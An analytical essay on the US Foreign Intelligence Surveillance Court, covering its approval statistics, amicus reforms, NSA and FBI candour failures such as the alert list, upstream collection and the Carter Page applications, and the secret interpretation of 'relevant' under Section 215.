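In 1981 the Justice Department asked the court to approve a physical search, but it also filed a memorandum arguing that the court had no power to approve one. The court agreed and turned the application down. The government had argued for this result, which, as Donohue explains, left the executive branch free to carry out such searches on its own authority unless Congress changed the law.

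One of the most important disputes in the court's history appears in the yearly total for 2002 as two modified approvals. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) reported that the court had approved 1,226 of that year's 1,228 applications and "approved as modified" the other two. The government considered those two to be partial denials and appealed them to the Court of Review, whose ruling removed the barrier between intelligence officers and criminal investigators.

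In a January 2025 opinion released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court refused a proposed use of a surveillance technique because the judge found that it did not meet the requirements of the 1978 Act. The court can therefore refuse the government on a point of law. But this case concerned the part of the Act that deals with individual targets, where the judges' task is most like their ordinary work.

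### From individual targets to whole programmes

The more serious criticism concerns the court's role since 2004, when the government began asking it to approve whole programmes. Until then it had mostly ruled on individual targets, much as trial judges do when the police ask for a warrant. To approve the bulk collection of phone records, or the yearly rules for Section 702, the court had to interpret a statute in the abstract and decide whether procedures were good enough for everyone they might affect.

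Section 702 surveillance also covers far more targets than individual orders do. The Justice Department counted between 500 and 999 targets of individual electronic surveillance orders in 2025. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) reports 349,823 Section 702 targets that year, up from 291,824 in 2024. The courts' statistics for 2024 list only three entries for Section 702, all modified, and an approval rate gives each of them the same weight as an order to wiretap one suspected spy.

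An opponent matters more when the court must decide what a statute means than when an application concerns one suspect. With a single suspect, an experienced judge can often see where the evidence is thin, and a mistake mainly harms that suspect and the people who talk to them. When the meaning of a statute is at issue, the strongest objection may be a line of precedent or a technical fact that the judge has never come across, and the government has little reason to develop it. A mistaken answer can affect millions of people, and other judges of the court may follow it. In these cases the agency also makes the individual decisions that judges used to make. Patel and Koreh point out in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) that NSA staff themselves decided whether they had enough suspicion to search the phone records for a particular number.

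The change also weakened the constitutional argument for the court. Article III limits federal judges to "cases or controversies", so they may not give advice on abstract questions. Goitein and Patel recount that in 1978 the Justice Department's legal advisers found it "difficult" to say whether a court that heard only the government met this test. The advisers concluded that it did, largely because its judges would apply the law to the facts of a particular case. That reasoning does not easily cover approving general rules for a programme.

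Some of this criticism came from people with long experience of the system. Walter Mondale, who served on the Church Committee as a senator, made the charge in the title of an article he co-wrote, *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (Mondale, Stein and Fisher 2016). James Robertson, who sat on the surveillance court from 2002 to 2005, wrote in his foreword to Goitein and Patel's study that he had no criticism of the judges, whom he considered careful and scrupulous. He blamed the "mission creep" of the statute they had to apply.

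Judges may also have deferred for a reason that an opposing lawyer could not have removed. A critical blog post, emptywheel's *How to Fix the FISA Court … Or Not*, quotes David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, on the court's first approval of bulk phone-records collection in 2006. Kris suggests that the collection may already have been under way, or could have gone ahead with the phone companies' voluntary help. In practice, the judge would then have been choosing between collection with court supervision and collection without it. A judge in that position might stretch the law to attach some rules to the programme. That motive is defensible, but it makes the court's approval poor evidence that Congress had authorised the programme.

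### Outside lawyers in the secret court

In 1978, the year the court was created, Senator William Hathaway suggested that the judges also hear from someone appointed to protect the rights of whoever the government wanted to wiretap. Congress did not adopt this, and Walton told senators in 2013 that the Act still gave the court no mechanism for inviting outside views. By then only one company, Yahoo, had contested the substance of a government directive in the court.

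After the Snowden disclosures, reformers proposed having an advocate argue against the government in court. The USA FREEDOM Act provided only for amici, who assist the court rather than represent the people under surveillance. The court decides whether a case is novel or significant enough to need an amicus, and even then it can decline to appoint one if it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. An amicus may argue for privacy, but may instead explain a technology or advise on another matter the judge wants to know about.

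Patel and Koreh examined the declassified decisions of the first five years and call the record "mixed at best". They found that the courts appointed no amicus in three matters they considered plainly novel or significant, including the approval of the Section 702 programme in 2016 and 2017. When the courts did appoint amici, they rejected most of the amici's legal arguments. The judges forced changes only on overwhelming evidence that agencies had broken the rules, and most of those changes were modest procedural requirements.

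The clearest success came in 2018. Congress had ordered agencies to record each term they used to search Section 702 material for Americans, but the FBI proposed to record all its search terms without marking which ones concerned Americans. The amici argued that this broke the statute, and the judge agreed. He also had evidence of improper FBI searches, some involving tens of thousands of identifiers. The Court of Review upheld the record-keeping ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. Its agents also had to write down a reason before reading the contents returned by a search for an American. The amici lost their broader argument that each search for an American was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

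Amici made judges answer objections in writing, and because the government has published some of those opinions, outsiders can judge the answers for themselves. The amici's defeats show less clearly whether the judges defer to the government even when they hear an opponent. Patel and Koreh come close to concluding that they do, writing that national security has the greatest sway over the judges. But a count of lost arguments has the same weakness as a count of approved applications. The amici may have lost because their arguments were worse, or because earlier rulings, some made without any amicus, bound the court or supported the government's position.

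Congress strengthened the system in April 2024. The court must now appoint at least one amicus whenever it reviews Section 702 certifications or procedures, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. It does not first have to decide whether the question is novel. The same law requires the court to appoint attorneys to review applications for individual wiretaps. It also generally requires that requests to extend surveillance of an American go to the judge who approved it before.

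The court used amici soon afterwards. On 19 July 2024 the government submitted amended Section 702 procedures, and four days later the court found that they raised novel or significant questions. According to ODNI, the court asked the amici, among other things, whether the law's new limits on FBI searches applied to information collected under older certifications. In 2024 the courts made seven appointments, counting each person appointed in a case separately. The appointments involved five people, and the courts never found that an appointment would be inappropriate.

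The government can also avoid an amicus by withdrawing its application, or rewriting it to remove the novel question, after the court mentions that it is considering an appointment. The Administrative Office reports no such cases in 2024. A withdrawal could be a success, since the government would have given up a doubtful request, but it would leave the legal question unanswered.

### Whether to create a permanent advocate

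Some reformers want a standing public advocate with a right to take part in important cases. The main argument for one is that the 2015 law relies on the judge to notice when a case is difficult, and a judge who has seen only a confidently argued government brief may not notice. An advocate who saw every filing could point out the difficulty, and would gain the experience that government lawyers get from appearing so often.

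An advocate could also correct an imbalance in appeals. The government can appeal when it loses, but when it wins a one-sided case, there is no opposing party to appeal. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to refer legal questions to the Court of Review itself, but this again depends on the judge having doubts. McNeal (2015) proposed a simpler remedy, in which the Court of Review would automatically examine every opinion containing a substantial interpretation of the law. Emptywheel objected that the second court would rely on the same government account as the first. McNeal replied that his plan would not solve everything but that Congress might plausibly pass it.

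The case against an advocate is strongest for routine applications. John Bates, a former presiding judge of the court, wrote to Congress on the judiciary's behalf in January 2014 that an advocate would be unnecessary in the vast majority of cases and might do harm. The advocate could not speak to the target or investigate independently, so it would add little to a dispute about whether someone was a foreign agent. Delay could matter in an urgent case. Appeals also raise a constitutional difficulty, because an advocate without a client may lack the kind of injury that Article III normally requires.

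These objections are much weaker against an advocate who appears only when the court reviews a programme or a new legal question. Such cases depend more on law than on one suspect's conduct, and the government often prepares them weeks in advance. James Carr, another former judge of the court, said that novel legal questions came up only "once in a very great while", so Clarke expects little change in the approval rate. Their rarity also suggests that an advocate for those cases would be little burden. The 2024 law partly provides for this under Section 702, although the judge can still decline to appoint an amicus, and the amicus has no right to appeal. Even a permanent advocate would usually have to argue from facts supplied by the government.

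## Candour: overseers who depend on the agency for their facts

The surveillance court usually hears only the government, so it depends on the government's duty of candour, which is the duty to tell the judge every material fact, including those that hurt its own case. The American Bar Association's model rules place this duty on any lawyer in a one-sided hearing, but only for facts the lawyer knows. The surveillance court's rules also require the government to tell the judge immediately if it discovers that it has misstated or left out a material fact.

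A judge may receive false information because an official lies or makes an avoidable mistake, such as copying a date wrongly or overlooking a document. The threat of punishment discourages lying, and a careful reviewer can catch many mistakes by comparing an application with the documents behind it. The hardest case is an agency that does not understand its own system, because its officials can give the judge a false description that all of them believe. Their good faith doesn't help the people whose records they search unlawfully, and neither punishment nor review helps much, because nobody knows there is anything to correct.

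### The phone-records alert list

When the court first approved the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006, it allowed NSA analysts to search the records only for a phone number or similar identifier that specific facts linked to terrorism. This standard was called reasonable, articulable suspicion. It mattered because nearly all the records belonged to people nobody was investigating.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of identifiers. Every day its computers compared the list with newly arrived phone records and alerted counterterrorism staff to any matches. In August 2006 the agency reported to the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that it had checked them all against the standard or a closely related test. It gave a similar description in every later report until December 2008. In fact, the list contained every identifier that interested the agency's counterterrorism analysts.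 On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, or about 11%, had met the standard.

Judge Walton set out the NSA's explanation in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March. Some staff had believed that the court's limits covered only "archived" records, meaning those already in certain databases, not incoming ones. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA escape the limits by choosing when to file the data. An NSA lawyer had drafted the false description and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. According to the agency, the reviewers had used the same terms to mean different things without noticing, and no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

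Walton did not find that anyone had lied, but he did not fully accept the agency's explanation that there had been a misunderstanding. The agency had also said that its lawyers approved the alert list because it resembled how the NSA handled other intelligence. If so, he wrote, the real cause was a decision to treat Americans' phone records like any other collection. If the agency's account was true, an oath wouldn't have prevented the problem. At a hearing in August 2006, another judge had asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the first report was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge, and a witness who shared the misunderstanding could honestly have done so.

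Justice Department lawyers exposed the fault. The U.S. government (2009) told the court that the lawyers had discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009. The department notified the court six days later. By then the NSA had run the unlawful comparisons every day for more than two and a half years.

Other violations had already begun to emerge. Thirty-one analysts had searched the phone records in April 2008 without realising it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that an analyst had to switch on access to the records deliberately. Two analysts then searched for another 280 unchecked identifiers. In February 2009 a wider review found a second automated tool that had been searching the records improperly since 2006. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA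 could say with adequate certainty whether it was obeying the rules, and that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

Walton let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly sworn that it was vital to national security, but he required analysts to get the court's approval for each search of the records. The exception was an imminent threat to life, when the government had to notify the court by five o'clock on the next working day. He also required sworn evidence that any technical fix had passed testing, and an account of what the programme had achieved. So far the government had pointed to 275 reports sent to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations. Walton did not think that opening a preliminary investigation was particularly significant in itself.

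A similar fault emerged later that year in an NSA programme that collected internet metadata in bulk. After a full review finished in August 2009, the agency discovered that it had been gathering data outside the court's orders since 2004. Almost every record included some data that the court had not authorised. Officials had repeatedly assured the judges that the programme collected only what the orders allowed.

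### What the NSA was taking from the internet

The next disclosure concerned the contents of messages. Under Section 702 the NSA copies some internet traffic as it crosses the networks of the large carriers, a method known as upstream collection. The court had approved this since 2008 on the understanding that the NSA took individual messages that were to or from a target's account, or that mentioned it in certain ways. On 2 May 2011 the government told the court in a letter that the equipment took whole "transactions", which can contain many separate messages, for example when an e-mail service sends a user the contents of an inbox. If one message in a transaction mentioned a target's address, the NSA kept the rest as well.

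The NSA had worked this way since before the court's first approval. Some of its engineers presumably knew what their equipment collected from the network, but that knowledge had not reached the court. An organisation can mislead a judge even when some of its staff know the truth, if those staff never see what the lawyers file.

John Bates, then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, asked how many purely domestic messages the NSA had collected. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, agency staff examined a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions from a six-month period. In the sample, 5,081 transactions were bundles of several messages, and ten of those bundles contained a message whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. Allowing for sampling error, the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000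 and 10,000 such bundles a year.

The court also asked about the other 90% of the sample, single messages that the staff had not checked. The NSA gave no estimate, but said domestic messages should be no more common among these than in the bundles. Bates applied the rate for the bundles, 10 out of 5,081 (about 0.197%), to roughly 11.9 million single messages and got about 23,000 domestic ones in six months, or 46,000 a year. Adding the two upper estimates gives the often-quoted figure of 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year.

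That figure is less certain than it looks, because it rests on ten bundles and on an assumption about the much larger group of single messages. It may also be slightly too low, because the staff could not tell whether another 224 bundles contained domestic messages. But the estimate was good enough for the legal question. The government argued that the number was tiny beside the roughly 26.5 million transactions it collected upstream each year. Bates replied that tens of thousands of protected communications was still a very large number.

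He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection programme. The other two concerned phone records and internet metadata.

Bates then refused part of the government's request, holding that the proposed handling of many of the bundles broke the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He gave the government 30 days to correct the problem or stop collecting the bundles. The law allowed collection to continue during the five months of review and the 30 days that followed. The government's new rules took effect on 31 October and, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later described, restricted access to the material most likely to contain domestic messages. They also cut how long upstream material could be kept, from five years to two, and barred analysts from searching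 it for known Americans. On 30 November the court found that the government had adequately corrected the deficiencies.

### The searches that the NSA reported late

Analysts broke the new ban on searching for Americans. The NSA's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, found violations in a limited set of searches from the first three months of 2015. Early results from a review by the agency's compliance office suggested that the problem was widespread in every period under review. The ban dated from 2011, so some violations may have occurred before the periods that the reviewers examined.

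The court knew about some improper searches, but not how common they were. The government did not mention the two reviews at the court's hearing on the yearly Section 702 rules on 4 October 2016. It told the court on 24 October, two days before the court's deadline for deciding whether to approve the rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), by Judge Rosemary Collyer, recalls that she blamed the silence on an institutional "lack of candor" and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue. Emptywheel's *NSA’s Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer’s “Lack of Candor” Accusations* recounts that an NSA lawyer had to explain at a later Senate hearing why the agency had taken ten months to tell the court.

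In the 2009 case, the NSA had, by its own account, misdescribed a system it did not understand. In 2016, part of the agency knew about the problem and the court did not, which is much closer to an ordinary breach of candour. The searches themselves may well have been inadvertent, as ODNI's notice *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* states, but that does not explain the delay in reporting them.

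The agency still had trouble understanding its systems. It mainly blamed human error, but some of its software searched the upstream material by default, so an analyst who forgot to exclude it broke the rule. Collyer thought analysts should have had to choose to include it. In January 2017 the NSA had not identified all the tools that could search this material, and it was still looking in March. The reviews had missed systems not connected to the agency's audit software.

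Collyer used the court's power to withhold approval. She extended the deadline to the end of January 2017, and when the government asked for a further extension to 26 May, she gave it only until 28 April. Meanwhile, the previous year's rules stayed in force. In March the government proposed to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and to destroy the upstream material it already held, except for some records analysts had derived from it. This was a larger concession than better training, and Collyer approved the new rules on 26 April.

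She also approved removing the ban that analysts had broken, reasoning that the messages which had made such searches most troubling would no longer be in the collection. This is sound if the new filters work, but it again depends on the NSA's description of what its equipment collects. In emptywheel's *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer’s Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion*, Marcy Wheeler writes that she thinks more highly of the court than most civil libertarians do, and credits it with some control over the executive branch, but that Collyer's ruling undermined her trust in it.

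### Carter Page and 29 other targets

Most of what the court learned in these episodes came from the government's lawyers and from the agency that had broken the rules. Inspectors general are another source of facts. They work inside a department but separately from the officials who run its programmes, and they can read the original files. When a programme is secret, their review may be the only way for someone other than an application's authors to check it against the evidence.

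The best-known example concerns Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia, and the court approved four applications to watch him in 2016 and 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. He told the Senate that his staff had found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 in total by the last (Horowitz 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

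Most of the omissions made Page look more suspicious than the full evidence did. The FBI did not tell the court that he had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, for its claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI reason to doubt those reports. Agents did not pass this on to the Justice Department, and all three renewal applications left it out.

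Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had deliberately acted wrongly, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. In the one clear case of dishonesty, Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2020 to altering an e-mail about Page's relationship with the other agency. But most of the 17 errors came from agents who failed to pass on or reconsider facts that weakened their case.

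The errors came to light in December 2019, about three years after the first application and long after the surveillance had ended. That month the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opened a case on the accuracy of the FBI's submissions, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. The court's January 2020 *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* credited the inspector general with much of what it had learned. Judges had approved the last two applications, but the Justice Department now conceded that by then, "if not earlier", the government had lacked probable cause to treat Page as a foreign agent.

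Page's case was politically exceptional, so Horowitz's office then audited a selection of other cases. The FBI had supposedly fixed this kind of problem in 2001, when it adopted the Woods Procedures. The court had complained in 2000 about errors in 75 terrorism applications. The procedures require an agent to keep a file with a supporting document for every fact in an application, and a supervisor must then check the file.

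Auditors selected 29 applications for surveillance of Americans, filed between 2014 and 2019, from eight FBI offices. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the FBI could not find the original files for four applications and that the other 25 files all had problems. The court ordered the Justice Department to assess the applications. The department acknowledged 209 errors, many of them trivial, such as wrong dates, but considered four material. In one of those four, the application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that he had done so to provoke the police.

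The auditors also found 209 statements that the file did not adequately support, though the FBI later found support elsewhere. A wider inventory showed that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

The review of the Page applications is hard to compare with the review of the other 29, so the department's finding of only four material errors in those 29 doesn't show that the Page applications were unusually bad. The department decided for itself which errors were material, and the inspector general's auditors made no judgement of their own. The auditors checked only whether the file supported what the application said. They did not look for relevant facts that the application had left out, and omissions were among the worst failures in Page's case. They also chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, so the results don't give an error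 rate for the thousands they did not read.

### Whether the system failed or worked

Critics of the surveillance court can point out that it repeatedly renewed these programmes and warrants on false information. The unauthorised collection of internet metadata lasted about five years, and the other faults lasted roughly two to three years or longer before the judges learned their extent. *FISA Violations*, a critical compilation, argues that the court has no independent means of checking compliance and has to rely on the government to report its own violations. Walton made a similar point in 2009, writing that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". The compilation also lists repeated complaints by judges about delay.

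Defenders point to how the court responded to the reports. Peter Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's surveillance review group, reviewed the court's compliance orders in testimony published by Alston & Bird, a law firm. The orders of 2009 and 2011 are strong evidence for the defence because nobody outside the government knew about them. Officials admitted serious violations when no journalist or opposing lawyer was asking, and judges imposed restrictions that the agencies would not have chosen. If the court had wanted only to protect the programmes, it could have quietly accepted the government's apologies.

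The critics are right that the court relies on others to tell it about faults. The judges detected none of these themselves, and learned of them from Justice Department lawyers, the agencies' own reviewers and two inspectors general. The defenders are largely right that the court responds well once warned. The judges and their staff asked good questions, and Bates's question about single messages revealed what was probably the larger group of domestic communications. But no judge could have asked it before May 2011, because the court did not yet know that the bundles existed.

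The known cases cannot show how many faults went undetected, but they give some reason to think there were more, because people who looked closely at one fault tended to find others. The NSA's review of the alert list turned up a second improper tool, and its review of internet metadata exposed five years of unauthorised collection.

Reports about rented computing power could go wrong in the same way. The person signing a cloud provider's yearly certification under the January 2024 proposal might know little about how the company's software linked accounts or measured use, and could honestly certify something false. The Commerce Department would be further from the facts than the surveillance court was, since the systems would belong to a private company. Auditors could check the provider's statements by sampling, but they would need access to the underlying records.

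### What the FBI's search counts can show

The newest figures cover the FBI's searches of Section 702 material for information about Americans. ODNI counted 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of about 94%. Congress and the FBI tightened the rules on searches during that period. The size of the drop suggests a real change in how agents use the material, and fewer searches mean fewer chances to intrude on someone's privacy.

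The count does not show how many searches broke the rules. A search for the victim of a foreign hacking attempt and a search for an agent's former spouse each add one to the total. ODNI counts distinct search terms, so repeated searches for the same person may add nothing, while one batch search for thousands of people can change the year's figure substantially. The number may also have fallen partly because agents stopped running useful, lawful searches. To find the rate of improper searches, someone would have to compare the agents' stated reasons with the case files for a sample of searches.

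The total also depends on software identifying each search and recording whether it concerned an American. The NSA reviews described in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 2017 opinion had a related weakness, because the count would have missed any improper searches made with tools that were not connected to the audit system.

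## Secret law: how public statutes acquired hidden meanings

The judges of the surveillance court sometimes lacked facts that the agencies had. The public could read the surveillance statutes but not even the court's interpretations of them, which for years were available only to a small group.

Secret law exists when the public can read a statute but not a binding interpretation of it. It differs from a secret fact, such as a target's name or the method for tapping a particular cable. If the court approves a wiretap on a foreign diplomat in Washington, the diplomat doesn't know about the wiretap, but anyone can look up the 1978 Act and see that the court may approve one. By contrast, people who read Section 215 in 2010 could see that the government might demand business records relevant to an investigation, but nothing in the text suggested that judges had applied those words to records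 of nearly every phone call in the country.

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law professor David Pozen distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that the government is withholding something and can guess roughly what it is, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. People can contest a shallow secret by suing for documents or pressing their representatives, but they have no reason to do either about a secret they don't suspect. Pozen treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

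The phone-records programme was in some respects a shallow secret, because people knew that the surveillance court issued classified orders, and USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA held a huge database of domestic calls. The legal interpretation behind it was a much deeper secret. Apart from hints given by two senators from 2011 onwards, outsiders had little reason to connect the database with the word "relevant" in the Patriot Act.

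### How "relevant" came to cover everyone's calls

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) traces the interpretation to July 2004, when Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of internet metadata under a different statute. The NSA had collected this data under STELLARWIND until March 2004, when it stopped after a dispute within the administration over whether parts of the programme were legal.

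Kollar-Kotelly relied on the law governing pen registers, devices that originally recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone. It allowed the government to use such a device, or its internet equivalent, to gather information relevant to an investigation. She accepted that only a very small percentage of the internet data would bear directly on terrorism, but reasoned that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA needed it to find the small number of useful records. She also wrote that the judgement of senior security officials deserved deference.

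Her approval let the NSA collect only from channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages. Its analysts could search only for accounts they had specific reason to suspect, and could follow those accounts' contacts for up to two steps, or "hops".

The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, described this as fitting the law to a programme that already existed. It pointed to a footnote in which Kollar-Kotelly acknowledged that Congress had never contemplated using pen registers for bulk collection, and to secret briefings at which officials told the court's judges about their search for a legal basis. The programme did come first, but the ACLU's further claim that the outcome was "all but prearranged" is harder to establish, because Kollar-Kotelly wrote a long opinion and added restrictions of her own.

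The phone companies had been handing over records without a court order. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed the part of STELLARWIND that intercepted the contents of international calls and e-mails, and by early 2006 USA Today reporters were investigating the phone records. The companies became nervous, so the government began looking for a court order that would compel them to co-operate.

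Congress was then publicly debating how to limit Section 215. In March 2006 it required the government to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Threat assessments, which the FBI can carry out without specific evidence of a threat, did not count as such investigations. Congress also limited the power to things that a grand jury or court could already demand. Legislators could reasonably have thought they were tightening the law. Two months later, the government cited the new wording as authority for collecting everyone's phone records.

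Its argument went like this:

1. The FBI is investigating several terrorist organisations.
2. Members of those organisations use telephones, so records of their calls are somewhere among the billions that phone companies hold.
3. Investigators don't know in advance which records those are, but they can find them by starting from a suspicious number and tracing its contacts, including old ones.
4. This works only if the NSA has already gathered the records in bulk.
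5. All the records are therefore relevant to the FBI's investigations.

The first four steps are at least plausible. The fifth is the problem, because it treats whatever a search tool needs as relevant to the investigation that uses the tool. The government supported this step mainly by citing Kollar-Kotelly's opinion, which it called "ground breaking and innovative". The government also argued that judges should defer to the executive branch about which information might matter for national security.

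The government also asked for three hops instead of two, explaining that telephone users, unlike e-mail users, do not usually contact many people at once. If every number has 50 contacts and none overlap, two hops reach 2,550 numbers and three reach 127,550.

According to the Privacy Board, the government did not address several obvious objections in its memorandum. Kollar-Kotelly had approved collection from selected channels, but this request had no similar limit. Section 215 provided for the FBI to receive records, but these would go to the NSA. The pen-register law was designed for collecting data as people generated it, and the government cited nothing in Section 215 that allowed the same. The Stored Communications Act protects customer records, and its exceptions did not include Section 215 orders. The government did not raise this problem with the court until late 2008. A lawyer for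 the phone companies' customers would probably have raised all four objections at the start.

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on 24 May 2006, one day after the memorandum was dated, although the court's staff may have seen a draft earlier. His ten-page order recited the findings that Section 215 required and set rules for handling the records, but did not explain why the records were relevant. Judges then renewed the programme about every 90 days. In 2008 the court wrote a short opinion on the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The court first explained its reading of "relevant" in full on 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after the Guardian's first story, in an opinion that Judge Claire Eagan wrote for the public.

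Eagan's reasoning was close to the government's. She wrote that terrorists' communications were somewhere in the records, that the NSA could find them only after collecting all of the records, and that all of the records were therefore relevant "out of necessity". She considered the relevance test easy to meet. By then the interpretation had been in force for more than seven years.

### The Privacy Board's answer

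In January 2014 the Privacy Board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The majority found that the records had no connection with any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. In its applications, the government listed several terrorist organisations and declared the same records relevant to the investigations of all of them. The majority said this treated essentially all phone records as relevant to essentially all terrorism investigations. It also adopted the objections about daily production, the NSA's role and the Stored Communications Act.

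Its main criticism was that the government's argument was circular. If a record becomes relevant because officials have a tool that needs it, officials can make any record relevant by building a larger tool. Terrorists also open bank accounts, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, so the same reasoning would let the government collect everyone's records of those activities once it had software to sort them.

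The government replied that courts often let investigators demand large sets of documents, most of which turn out to be useless. The majority agreed, but pointed out that the facts of the case always limit the demand. An investigator who suspects a doctor of fraud can obtain many of that doctor's patient files, including those of honestly treated patients. The suspicion about the doctor explains why the investigator wants those files and not every doctor's. The phone-records programme had no equivalent limit. The government offered only the general facts that terrorists use telephones and that the NSA's method required bulk collection.

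The board then examined whether the programme had been useful, with access to classified briefings and documents. It let intelligence officials correct a draft of its factual account. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It also provided extra leads on people already under suspicion, which largely duplicated the FBI's work, and evidence that some foreign plots had no American connection.

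The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had both served in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush. Brand called the statutory question difficult and the government's reading reasonable. She thought the courts should settle the question, because the board lacked opposing legal briefs. She also feared that condemning officials years later for relying on court orders would make agencies timid. Cook considered the government's reading permissible, though not the only possible one.

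Brand wrote that the programme's main benefit was making records immediately available in a crisis, so the absence of a foiled plot proved little. She cited officials who believed that the programme could have helped prevent the attacks of 2001. Her argument is a fair objection to judging a programme by seven years of results, since major attacks are rare. But it could also justify almost any data collection indefinitely, and Brand accepted that the government should regularly reassess the programme's value.

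The disagreement was narrower than the vote suggests. Both dissenters joined the recommendation for immediate changes, including dropping the third hop and keeping the records for less time. Cook agreed that the executive branch had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. She accepted every transparency proposal except the one for the government to make public the scope of its powers to conduct surveillance affecting Americans.

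### What the ordinary courts decided

The board's finding was not binding. The ACLU had sued to stop the programme in June 2013, and it was able to sue because the leaked order showed that the NSA was collecting records from its phone company. A trial judge, William Pauley, accepted the government's reading of "relevant" and dismissed the case that December. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, reversed him in *ACLU et al v Clapper* (2015).

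The government first argued that phone customers had no right to bring such a case. Section 215 let a company that received an order challenge it before the surveillance court, but did not mention the company's customers. The judges replied that Congress had probably left customers out because it expected them never to learn of an order, which was very different from deciding that they could not sue if they did. If the government had won on this point, only phone companies could have challenged an interpretation that affected nearly everyone, and they had little reason to object.

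To assess relevance, the judges compared the programme with the broadest demands for documents the government could find. In one case, a court had upheld a demand for records of every money order above $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City over more than two years. In another, a doctor suspected of fraud had to produce at least seven years of patient records. The judges noted that each demand was limited by the facts of an investigation or by a period of time, whereas the phone-records orders required new records every day with no foreseeable end. The same appeals court had once considered it excessive to demand everything in an accountant's three filing cabinets.

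The judges concluded that the NSA was storing the records for investigations that might begin later, which was even further from a definite investigation than the threat assessments Congress had excluded. They thought Congress might decide to allow such a collection, but they would expect it to do so only after substantial debate and in unmistakable language. They therefore rejected the argument that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by extending Section 215 while the programme was running. The Privacy Board had rejected it too, partly because accepting it would stop citizens from holding legislators responsible for a choice hidden from the public.

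The ruling did not stop the collection immediately. Section 215 briefly expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under it after a six-month transition. Later that month Judge Michael Mosman of the surveillance court declined to follow the Second Circuit, whose decisions do not bind that court, and let collection continue until the transition ended. Two federal courts therefore held opposite views of the same public statute for the programme's last months, though this time anyone could read both opinions.

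In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion as the Second Circuit. Basaaly Moalin and three other Somali immigrants had been convicted in 2013 of sending, or conspiring to send, $10,900 to a terrorist organisation in Somalia. Moalin was the only suspect the programme had arguably helped to identify. The court held that the collection broke the statute and said it may have violated the Fourth Amendment, but upheld the convictions because the collection had not tainted the evidence at trial.

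*Moalin* also showed how hard it is to assess a secret programme from officials' public statements. After the leaks, officials defended the phone-records programme partly by citing this prosecution. The judges read the classified file and found that the phone records had not been necessary to obtain the wiretap on Moalin. Lawfare's *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* notes that the panel called the officials' claims inconsistent with the classified record. Nobody without access to that file could have known that the most prominent public example of the programme's value was misleading.

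### The case for the secret interpretation

Defenders can point out that the government took a programme that had run on the president's authority and brought it before a court. Cook thought officials deserved credit for this, and counted at least fifteen federal judges who had authorised the programme. She and Brand also argued that collecting records is less intrusive than reading them. The phone records did not include subscribers' names, and according to Cook, less than 0.0001% of people had their information looked at.

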